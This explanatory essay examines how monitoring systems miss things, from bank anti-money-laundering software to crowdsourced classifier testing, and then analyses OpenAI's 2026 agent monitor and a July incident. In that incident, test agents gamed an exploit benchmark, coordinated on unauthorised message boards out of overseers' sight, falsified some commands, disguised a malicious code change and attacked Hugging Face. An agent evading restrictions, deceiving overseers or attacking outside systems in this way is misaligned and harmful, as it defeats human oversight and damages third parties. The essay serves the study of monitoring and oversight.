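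Adding unflagged activity to the training data and labelling it harmless is worse, because every miss becomes an example of innocent behaviour and the model learns to score similar activity even lower.

Below-threshold samples provide some of the missing verdicts. If they show that the threshold is too high, the bank lowers it, and the next sample covers slightly lower scores. This process can't find activity that the software never reads or a kind of laundering that it scores as completely ordinary. To find these, a bank needs random samples or information from outside the software.

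Some of that information comes from the police. A group of shell companies that claimed to deal in gold, diamonds and jewelry opened accounts at TD in 2021 and moved nearly $120 million through them in about 13 months. TD filed no report on the group until law enforcement alerted the bank in April 2022. A verdict on such a case is useful for training because the software missed the case, but it arrives late and represents only the launderers the police have found.

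### Reasons not to look

When a bank finds a miss, it has to file a report, and repeated finds are an argument for a lower threshold and more staff. Misses the bank doesn't find have consequences for it only if an outside investigator discovers them. At U.S. Bank, the employee who wrote the minutes left out the real reason for ending the tests, partly because he knew the OCC could ask to see the minutes and would disapprove.

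He also managed the monitoring software and wrote its "validation" himself, although examiners had asked for an independent one. He asked a colleague to sign his version and noted that an outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars. At TD, senior managers expected the compliance budget to stay flat from year to year, and staff heard that new rules were "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely necessary.

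The law uses financial penalties to discourage banks from staying ignorant. In civil cases under the reporting law, reckless disregard and willful blindness count as acting willfully, so declining to look is no defence. U.S. Bancorp forfeited $528 million. TD agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $1.43 billion, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024), and FinCEN imposed a record civil penalty of $1.3 billion. FinCEN also penalized a former U.S. Bank official personally for keeping the caps after subordinates and regulators warned him about them.

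These penalties may not make banks more willing to test. U.S. Bank's own test results became some of the best evidence that its managers knew about the misses, and a bank that never tested would not have produced that evidence. The penalties also came years after the misses, while the bank saved on staff immediately.

### Testing rules in 2026 and the burden argument

US banks have long had to arrange independent testing of their anti-money-laundering programs. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would keep this requirement and distinguish failures in a program's design from failures in its day-to-day operation. TD's unmonitored payments look like a design failure, and U.S. Bank's unread wire alerts look like an operating one. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, testers would have to consider whether a program effectively identifies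 illicit finance as well as whether it complies with the rules. The law firm Pillsbury explains that banks would also have to update their risk assessments when they introduce new products, a requirement that would have applied to Zelle. The comment period closed on June 9, 2026.

The proposal lists independent testing among four required parts of a program, but the list does not mention below-threshold testing or checking which transactions the rules cover. A bank could satisfy such a general requirement with weak tests. TD had an internal audit department and hired several consultants, but FinCEN still found that TD's independent testing had failed to identify material gaps.

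Regulators have loosened their guidance on testing the software itself. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on April 17, replaced the bank regulators' 2011 guidance on how banks should check their models. The OCC (2026) states that the new version sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. It also withdrew a 2021 statement on applying the old guidance to anti-money-laundering systems, and excluded generative and agentic AI from the new guidance.

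The argument for asking less of banks is that wider monitoring would flood investigators with false alarms and distract them from serious cases. FinCEN's announcement, reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs*, presents the proposal as a way of keeping criminals out, "not burying America's banks in more red tape". The proposal would let banks move resources from lower to higher risks.

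TD's records partly support this argument. In 2018 the bank had a backlog of over 70,000 alerts, and analysts handled fewer than 60% within the target time. A consultant reported in 2019 that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that they limited the attention staff could give to high-risk customers. Adding every high-risk country to the rules on cash machine withdrawals would have increased the monthly alerts from those rules by more than 250%. TD estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle the projected alerts from its new system. If a bank lowers its thresholds without hiring anyone, r rises, but h1 may fall by more because alerts wait for months or get a hasty review.

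U.S. Bank spent more than $200 million on improvements after 2015, and by 2018 it had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts. Its look-back required about 11 reviews for each late report. A similar search of wages and bill payments would probably find much less per review, so reviewing them as closely as cash or wires would be hard to justify.

The burden argument is about reviewing every alert, but a test needs only a sample. U.S. Bank's case for lowering its thresholds rested on 47 reviews in 2009. Checking which rules screen which types of payment requires no customer reviews. The burden argument is also weakest for the activity that U.S. Bank's tests covered, where about half of the extra reviews would have led to a report.

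## Paying people to find what a classifier misses

At U.S. Bank and TD Bank, finding a miss meant extra work and legal risk, so staff had little reason to look for one. In *Beat the Machine* (2011, with a journal version in 2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost reversed this incentive. They paid members of the public to find pages that a classifier got wrong, and paid more when the classifier had been more confident.

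They worked with data from AdSafe Media, a company that helped advertisers keep their ads away from offensive web pages. One classifier scored pages for hate speech and another for adult content. If either missed an offensive page, nobody was likely to notice. Missed credit card fraud is easier to count, because customers complain about charges they didn't make.

Hate speech makes up less than 0.1% of web pages. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 5% of hateful pages and 5% of harmless ones. Even at 0.1%, a random sample of 20,000 pages would include about 20 hateful ones, and the classifier would miss about one of them. A person would have to read all 20,000 pages to find it.

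### Confident errors

Some misses are much harder to find than others. Suppose the classifier flags pages that score 0.5 or more for hate speech, on a scale from 0 to 1. A hateful page that scores 0.45 is a near miss, and one that scores 0.01 is a confident error, which researchers also call an "unknown unknown". Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch the near miss, but lowering it enough to catch the confident error would flag a large part of the web.

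Sampling uncertain cases doesn't help either, because a page that scores 0.01 never enters the sample. The usual methods for choosing pages for people to label pick those with scores near the threshold, where the classifier is most often wrong. U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests worked the same way.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) explains how these errors arise, using the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may rely on colour alone and label a white dog a cat with high confidence. It would make the same mistake with every white dog. Because such errors come in groups, finding one is a strong clue to others.

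Many systems still send people only the uncertain cases. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* illustrates this with a cat classifier, where a person checks a photo only if the model is unsure. Bachar, Levi and Ben-Porat (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, propose a more refined version for content moderation by large language models (LLMs). A second model learns to predict when the LLM's verdict is wrong, using the probabilities the LLM assigned and indicators of why it was uncertain. People review the cases with a high predicted risk of error, and the system automates the rest. Because the second model learns from labelled examples, it could catch some confident errors, but only of kinds that resemble those in the examples.

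Confident errors may be becoming more common as companies use LLMs to label training data. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop* (2026) compares TikTok hate speech classifiers trained on human labels with others trained on LLM labels. The share of errors made with a confidence above 0.90 was 2–14% with human labels, 11–30% with labels from a GPT model, and 21–39% with labels from a Qwen model. This pattern held even for the LLM-trained classifiers that made fewer errors overall. Reviewers who checked only verdicts with a confidence of 0.90 or less would never see these errors.

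### Four versions of the game

Attenberg and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first version, players submitted the addresses of web pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned one cent for every five addresses, plus up to 50 cents for each page the classifier had misclassified. Separate, trusted judges decided what each page contained. Their judgments took from a few minutes to a few hours, so players couldn't tell whether they were playing well.

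The second version showed players the classifier's verdict immediately and asked whether they agreed. This caused two problems. Players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because false alarms are much easier to find than misses. Some also cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the verdict was wrong.

The third version split the game into two tasks. In the first, people looked only for offensive pages that the classifier had passed, and in the second, only for harmless pages it had flagged. In the first task, the system could immediately reject any page that the classifier had clearly labelled offensive.

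The final version tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. Players earned the full 50 cents for finding an error the classifier had made with close to 100% confidence, and less for one made with 75% confidence. They also got a small bonus for a page that the classifier had labelled correctly with low confidence, such as 60%.

### What the players found

The researchers compared the game with the industry's standard check, in which people read a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores. People find more errors in such a sample than in a simple random one because low-confidence pages make up a larger share of it than of the web.

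| Classifier | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among players' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

The comparison somewhat favours the game because players saw the classifier's verdict before submitting a page. They could discard pages it had labelled correctly, so the submissions are only some of the pages they looked at. A talk from the same year, *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011), reported a much larger gain, with error rates among submissions 10 to 100 times the base rate. The table is a stricter test because its baseline already favours pages likely to be wrong.

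The kinds of error differed more than the rates did. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had passed an offensive page with 100% confidence, while most errors in the sample were close to its decision threshold.

The errors that players found also shared patterns. The researchers trained a new model to separate the offensive pages from the harmless ones among these errors, and it did well on errors it had not seen, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. A model trained on the sampled pages did poorly on the players' finds, and vice versa, so the two methods were finding different errors. One gap that players discovered was pornography in several languages.

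Players also avoided much of the rare-target effect, in which people overlook things they seldom see, because they could go straight to sites where they expected hateful pages instead of reading thousands of harmless ones. This works for web pages, emails or company records, which people can search using what they know about the world, but airport officers have no equivalent way to search unflagged luggage.

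### Software that chooses where people look

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave people a simpler job. Their software chooses the items and a person only labels them. It first divides the items that the classifier labelled confidently into groups with similar features and similar confidence, such as pictures of white chihuahuas. It then reviews one item from each group and keeps choosing the group with the highest value of

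average reward so far + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where n is the total number of reviews and nᵢ is the number in that group, with older results counting for less as a group runs out of items. The first term favours groups that have already produced errors, and the second favours groups that have had few reviews.

In the cat and dog test, the software concentrated on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training pictures, and picked few white cats. Across four datasets, it did better than both random sampling and choosing the items the classifier was least confident about.

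These tests were easier than most screening. In three of the datasets, the researchers created the gaps by removing whole subgroups from the training data. In the fourth, they trained on electronics reviews and tested on book reviews. They also let people check 20% of the confident items, which would be about 200,000 checks in the earlier example of a million items. With only 20 misses among the 999,000 unflagged items, people would find no errors in most groups for a long time, and the software would have nothing to guide it.

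Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that counting errors rewards finding the same kind repeatedly. When they rebuilt the image test, even the best possible policy under the earlier reward found mostly tabby cats near a cage. They proposed scoring a set of found errors by how well it covers all the items the classifier labelled confidently. Each item contributes its confidence multiplied by its similarity to the nearest known error, so a second tabby near a cage adds almost nothing compared with the first error of a new kind.

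In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law use software to write simple rules that approximate how the model reaches its confident verdicts, then ask crowd workers to produce examples that break the rules.

### People against language models

Recent comparisons suggest that people still catch some of the mistakes that language models make. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) tested models that process text, images and video on brand safety, which was also AdSafe's business. Every model classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as being about drugs, alcohol or tobacco. Two models put a video titled "grass dealer", about a lawn care company, in the same category. Gemini models labelled adult content about sex toys as children's content. The models did worse on content in languages other than English, where players had also found a gap in 2011. In a few cases, the human reviewers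 were wrong and the models were right.

People still need to search for model errors. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) grouped test questions by their known categories and found sizable groups on which a language model often failed. Automated methods for discovering such groups had mixed success at finding these.

These studies compared verdicts on material that the researchers had already chosen. To learn how much people would find in a live stream of content, someone would have to pay them to search it. An operator would also want to know how much both the people and the classifier missed.

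### The two-list estimate

An operator can estimate that total from two independent searches. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second.

Suppose the machine finds n1 threats, people find n2, and m threats are on both lists. If people are as likely to find a threat that the machine flagged as one it missed, they should find the same share of the machine's list as of all threats. So m/n1 equals n2/total, which gives

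total = n1·n2/m

The machine's estimated recall is n1/total, or m/n2, which is the share of the people's finds that the machine also flagged. If the machine finds 80 threats, people find 50, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100 and the machine's estimated recall is 80%. The two lists together contain 90 threats, so about 10 remain unfound. With only 50 human finds, the machine's recall could plausibly be between about 66% and 90%.

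The method works even if people don't find every threat. In this example, they missed half and still gave a good estimate of the machine's recall. By comparison, the elusion test in the million-item example would take 150,000 reviews to give a rougher estimate.

The weak point is the assumption that the machine and people find threats independently. Suppose there are again 100 threats, and the machine finds 80 and people find 50, but both are better at finding easy ones, so they find 48 of the same threats. The estimated total falls to 83, and the machine's recall appears to be 96%. The formula implies that both missed only about one threat, when they actually missed 18. In terms of the earlier covariance c, the estimate equals the true total multiplied by rh/(rh + c), where r and h are the shares of all threats that the machine and people find. Here c is 0.08, so the estimate is 0.40/0.48,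 or 83%, of the true total.

The error can also go the other way. If people and the machine are good at finding different threats and only 32 threats are on both lists, the estimated total is 125 and the machine's recall appears to be 64%.

The first error occurred in the Manchester cervical screening trial, where doctors found more than three times as many lesions missed by both readings as the two-list formula estimated.

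Separate estimates for different kinds of threat can reduce the bias. In the table below, the 80 machine finds and 50 human finds from the second example include both plain and disguised threats.

| Kind of threat | True number | Machine finds | People find | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 60 | 46 | 46 | 60 |
| Disguised | 40 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Both kinds, one estimate | 100 | 80 | 50 | 48 | 83 |

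Adding the separate estimates gives the right total, but in practice the estimate for disguised threats would be very uncertain because it depends on only two shared finds. If neither side found any threats of a third kind, the lists would contain no sign that such threats existed.

### Which blind spots people share

The bias depends on why the machine misses things. Ambiguous items tend to be hard for both people and machines. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), five language models had error rates of 3.8–10.1% on 79 cases that human annotators found clear and 23.8–47.6% on 21 cases that they found uncertain. The second group is small, and a model's "error" there may be a reasonable disagreement with an unsure person. Similarly, in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers disagreed with one another more on texts where language models disagreed, and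 on texts where the study's other human annotators disagreed.

When a classifier fails because of a gap in its training data, as with the white dogs, people need not fail too, since anybody can see that a white dog is a dog. Untrained players found many of the classifier's most confident errors with little apparent difficulty, which suggests that most of those errors were of this kind. Independent human search therefore works best on threats that the classifier misses because its training data contained nothing like them, and it helps much less with threats that are hard for everyone to spot.

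Crowd workers may themselves use language models, which is a newer source of shared blind spots. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* disabled copying and pasting in its crowd task and added bot checks to reduce this. A searcher who asks a chatbot whether a page is hateful contributes another machine's list, and if the classifier is a similar model, the two lists will overlap far too much.

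### Why searchers should not see the machine's flags

Searchers who see the flags can ruin the estimate even if they are honest and careful. If they work through the flagged items first and find all 50 of their threats there, m is 50, the estimated total is 80, and the machine appears to have missed nothing. If they skip flagged items because someone else is handling them, m is close to zero and the estimated total becomes enormous. The game is an extreme case of skipping flagged items. It paid for errors, so a page that the classifier had correctly flagged with high confidence earned nothing, and the finds can't be used to estimate the classifier's recall.

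Flags also affect where people look. When Attenberg and colleagues showed players the classifier's verdicts, the players turned to false alarms, though the payment rule also made those attractive. In the airport study described earlier, misplaced alarms made screeners worse at detecting knives. Neither result measures how much less people find in unflagged items, which matters most here. Both are still good reasons to hide the flags, as the Manchester trial did, and doing so takes little effort.

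Hiding the flags from searchers requires both removing the marks and mixing flagged items with unflagged ones, as in the court's validation protocol for legal documents. Searchers who receive only unflagged items know that the machine has passed all of them.

An operator who only wants to find misses instead needs searchers who know as much as possible about the classifier's weaknesses. Players improved by seeing how the classifier responded to pages, and Vandenhof and Law deliberately show people a summary of the machine's rules. Measuring recall calls for a separate group that works blind.

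### Cost, cheating and unusual finds

Prices from 2011 suggest that paying for each find costs roughly the same per error as the stratified sample. According to Ipeirotis, a student intern could classify 200 websites an hour for $15, or 7.5 cents each. If judging hate speech took as long, 100 submissions to the game would cost $7.50 to judge, plus 20 cents in basic payments and at most $13.50 in bonuses for the 27 errors. That is at most 79 cents per error, compared with about 83 cents in the stratified sample.

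The game is a far cheaper way to find confident errors than reading random pages. At these prices, each error made at 100% confidence costs at most about $3.15, even if the other errors are worth nothing. Reading 20,000 random pages to find one miss of any kind would cost $1,500 with interns. Ipeirotis's Mechanical Turk workers, who classified 2,500 sites an hour for $12, would do it for about $96. The $3.15 figure leaves out the cost of building the game and the time players spent on pages they didn't submit.

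Some players cheated to earn the rewards. The trusted judges and split tasks dealt with the crudest cheating, but players who found a gap in the classifier, such as pornography in several languages, kept submitting pages from it. Ipeirotis therefore paid the most for confident errors that the researchers couldn't have predicted, less for confident errors of a known kind, and least when the classifier was already uncertain. This scheme is close to the coverage measure that Bansal and Weld later formalised.

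The immediate verdicts also create a risk, because somebody who wants to publish hateful pages next to advertisements could test page after page to learn what gets past the classifier. An operator facing determined opponents would have to restrict the game to people it trusts. Ipeirotis has also used experts as searchers. He told the NYU Center for Data Science that his team was asking independent financial analysts to come up with kinds of misconduct that a detection system for financial institutions had not yet caught.

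False reports can also distort the two-list estimate. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that crowd workers agreed with the other human annotators less than language models did. Suppose people report the 50 real threats from the first example plus 10 harmless items that the machine didn't flag. If nobody checks the reports, the estimated total rises from 100 to 120 and the machine's estimated recall falls to 67%.

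The most serious objection is that the errors people find may not resemble the threats that matter. Attenberg and colleagues give hatred of dwarves and of data miners as real examples of rare hate speech. A player earns as much for finding such a page as for finding a type that appears on thousands of sites. Bansal and Weld make the same criticism of methods that value every error equally. Ipeirotis planned to search the web for pages similar to each new kind of error to measure how common it was, and to pay more for common ones. The researchers also argue that a rare error can do harm, since one advertisement on a hateful site can damage a company's reputation.

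Finding a classifier's misses also doesn't fix the classifier. Ipeirotis reported that the researchers could not add the players' finds to the existing classifier without making it worse. Too many extreme examples in the training data can distort a model's verdicts on ordinary pages. But a separate model could learn the finds, so an operator could run both models and flag any page that either one scores highly. Lakkaraju and colleagues also suggest no longer using the classifier's verdict for any item in a group where people have already found confident errors. Those items could go to human reviewers instead.

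## AI agents at OpenAI in 2026: activity that no monitor flagged

Employees complain when an AI agent they are working with misbehaves, which gives a company that monitors its agents a second way to find misbehavior with little extra work. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every session its employees had complained about. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The monitors that read agents' reasoning raised no alert because OpenAI was not running them on those agents.

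### The March monitor

OpenAI's staff use AI agents to write and run code. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that runs on the AI model GPT-5.4 Thinking and reviews what the agents did. The monitor receives the whole session, including the agent's commands, their results and its chain of thought (the text a model writes while working out what to do). Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it assigns suspicious behaviour a category and a severity and alerts the people who investigate.

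In five months, the monitor scanned tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. Those 1,000 sessions average about 46 a week, close to the rate at which people read flagged transcripts at Anthropic.

Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unread, and most of that came from custom or local setups. If there were 20 million sessions, up to 20,000 could have gone unread, 20 times as many as raised moderate alerts.

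Human reviewers saw only the sessions flagged as problematic. OpenAI defends this partly on privacy grounds, because it limits how much reviewers read of their colleagues' work. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions would give up some of that privacy.

The alerts were useful. In one case, an agent that had been denied access tried several ways around the restriction before complying. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not stop them.

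### Employee reports as a second list

OpenAI's claim about employee reports is a two-list comparison like the one in the previous section, and it puts the monitor's recall at 100%. The strength of this evidence depends first on the number of employee reports, which Tarre's account does not include. For any given number of reports, the rule for samples with no misses gives the lowest plausible recall.

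| Employee reports, all flagged | Lowest recall still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 100 | 97% |

These limits assume that employees were as likely to notice misbehaviour the monitor missed as misbehaviour it flagged, which is doubtful. Employees notice when an agent deletes the wrong file or ignores an instruction, but such behaviour is also easy to recognise in a transcript. If an agent quietly does something improper during a long task and still returns a good result, its user has little reason to complain.

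Suppose 200 sessions involve misbehaviour, which is obvious to the user in 100 of them. The monitor flags all the obvious ones and 20 of the others. Employees report 30 sessions, all obvious. Because the monitor flagged every reported session, the two-list formula estimates a total of 120, which implies that the monitor missed none. The monitor actually missed 80, so its recall is 60%.

Employees have some advantages over the monitor. They know what they asked for, and they may discover damage days after the monitor has read the session. Reports based on that knowledge would properly test the monitor, but the published claim doesn't separate them from complaints about obvious failures. It also can't include reports from sessions the monitor didn't read, since the monitor could not have flagged those. Either nobody reported a problem in those sessions or OpenAI left such reports out of the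 comparison.

The monitor also flagged incidents that nobody had reported, so employees' recall was below 100%. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed something in real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI noted that this test was easier than real use in several respects.

### How the July intrusion came to light

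The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities and intended to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplies software packages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used this message board between July 8 and July 13 and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models,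 and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report published the same day describe what the company noticed and when. The table combines both with Hugging Face's account.

| Date | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July outage did not know of the board or its significance |
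| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning of OpenAI's research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Responders investigating an outage found that someone had taken administrator control of the package server | OpenAI repaired the server and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| By July 13 | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | It locked the agents out and disclosed the attack on July 16 |
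| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere | The two companies connected their investigations |

AI models sorting Hugging Face's security records picked out the signals that revealed the attack on the company, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face did not know who was responsible. It reported the attack to law enforcement and blamed an unidentified autonomous agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

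On July 17, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI went back to Hugging Face with the credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It also reported that the name of OpenAI's package server had appeared in its investigation.

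In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering "this anomalous activity internally" and Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. Both can be true because the companies detected different things. The alert on July 19 came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to the technical report, this attack played no part in the chain of events behind the Hugging Face breach. By then, Hugging Face had been free of the agents for six days. OpenAI discovered its role in the breach by following up this later attack.

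The published dates for the attack also differ. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions from July 9 to July 13, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's servers to July 11–13. Hugging Face's start date is probably earlier because it worked from logs on an outside computing service that the agents had been using since July 9.

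The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problem behaviour to realise that its models were responsible. The delay was about eight weeks if measured from the late-May observation.

Hugging Face may not have ended the attack alone. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, a day before the lockout. They think an outside process probably shut these agents down before their work was finished, but they could not identify the process. Hugging Face then removed the remaining agents.

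Wijk and colleagues could not check most of OpenAI's account of its own conduct. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7–13. Wijk and colleagues give the official scope as June 26 to July 13, but they saw only one transcript from before the server was replaced. The earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and the July 19 activity were outside that scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues state that they disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions.

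Several OpenAI researchers told them that these models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, which gives some support for that date. The rest of the account of who knew what inside OpenAI relies on OpenAI's own word.

### Never watched, or watched and missed

The July attack does not contradict OpenAI's claim that its March monitor covered more than 99.9% of the relevant traffic, because that figure counted employees' sessions with coding agents and excluded test runs. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal use of its most advanced models and on their training runs. It did not cover every training or inference workload in which models used tools.

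OpenAI states that its chain-of-thought monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". No model read the reasoning of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in the July tests, so their plans were never scored and a lower threshold could not have caught them. TD Bank had the same kind of gap with payments that no rule covered. The intrusion therefore can't be used to measure the March monitor's recall.

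OpenAI's security tools did work at least twice before the attack, however. The alert on June 27 led responders to the right test run and to the message board, but they let the run continue. This is a failure of h1 in the recall formula, because people dismissed a correct flag. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as showing that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

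The late-May observation is closer to the case of the bank branch staff. Somebody at OpenAI saw the behaviour, but the people who could have stopped it did not learn of it. Even on July 5, the leaders responsible for the response did not understand that agents had been communicating with one another, although responders had traced the June 27 activity to a message board. They treated the incident as a server security flaw and repaired the server. When the tests resumed, agents built a new message board within two days.

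There is also some evidence that the security tool missed activity it was monitoring. The new board appeared on July 8, but OpenAI dates its detection of the new activity to July 19. The tool had detected suspicious activity in the research environment before that period and did so again at the end of it. If it covered the same systems in between, it missed 11 days of activity by agents sending tens of thousands of messages. However, OpenAI had changed those systems after the July 5 incident, so the coverage may have changed too.

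Activity during training is harder to classify. Agents first used the package server as a message board during training runs in May, and OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication had become more common over one of the runs that contributed to the research model. OpenAI had been monitoring "many" of its most advanced training runs, but its published account leaves open whether this was one of them. The behaviour may therefore have developed under monitoring without anyone stopping it, or in a run that was not monitored.

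The evidence suggests that the agents' reasoning during the attack was never watched. Even so, the security alerts show that OpenAI had enough information to intervene earlier. Wider monitoring alone would not have prevented a repeat of June 27.

### Would the monitors have caught it?

OpenAI later ran its monitors on the stored records of the attack. It reports that the monitoring system it had deployed by August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

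OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's recall for "the types of behavior that occurred in the incident". Detecting the same incident afterwards therefore does not show how well the monitor would have done in July, or how well it will detect a different kind of attack. As with the legal audits, a fair test would need new cases.

The claim also lacks a false-alarm rate, which matters a lot here because ExploitGym asks agents to break into software. A monitor that flags hacking will flag agents doing what OpenAI asked. According to the OpenAI technical report, the filters in its commercial products would have marked risky ExploitGym answers as unsafe. That would include legitimate answers, so it is weak evidence that the filters could have picked out the agents that went beyond the test. A separate tool that reviews actions needing special permission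 did better. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attack record tested.

An alert a day ahead would also have helped only if somebody had stopped the agents. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that, for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued unless someone made a case for stopping it. The new rule reverses that default, which should raise h1 but also interrupt more work.

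OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The requirement closes the gap in monitoring that the July agents exposed, but it won't catch threats that the monitors fail to flag.

### What the stored records could show

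Once OpenAI knew about the attack, finding the agents that had taken part depended heavily on the choice of search terms. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues, who were investigating, about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of particular systems. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board, which returned 1,196 transcripts. The two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts, so the second search did not return roughly 100 of those in the first set.

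To check for misses, Wijk and colleagues then picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts were incomplete, so the collection contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This random sample is a better test of recall than the comparison with employee reports, because they drew it from a nearly complete list of messages.

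The result applies only to that board. Agents also communicated in other places, including outside services. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the package server went through the main board, and Wijk and colleagues found this plausible but did not check it carefully. An agent that cheated alone and never used the board would not appear in the second search.

The records may also be unreliable. Over 7% of the transcripts contained a few commands agents had falsified, all of them small experiments that were easy to spot. Wijk and colleagues found no sign of larger deception but could not rule it out. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see. These two findings conflict unless the monitors read a different log from the transcripts Wijk and colleagues received.

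Some evidence was already gone. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that replacing the package server in early July erased the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI's technical report states that the company preserved the old server's storage, but that may not have included the messages.

Hugging Face instead had evidence of what the agents did on its systems and on the outside computing service, which was enough to detect the attack and reconstruct it in detail, but not to show why the agents did it. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that most already had a way to produce the answers. These agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored, because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers.

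### How much of the searching people did

Machines did most of the reading at both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* reports that Hugging Face used AI agents to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions in hours instead of days. Commercial AI models refused some of the work because their safety controls treated the attack data as dangerous, so Hugging Face switched to an open model running on its own computers. OpenAI used its monitors to review millions of agent runs.

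Reading all 1,300 transcripts was hardly practical for Wijk and colleagues. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the transcripts averaged one million tokens each, one person reading at 250 words a minute would need about 36 working years to read them all. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They interviewed nine researchers, read selected excerpts and gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of findings.

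The investigators describe the analysis agents as often unreliable. One left out a large amount of data from a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the attack had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious.

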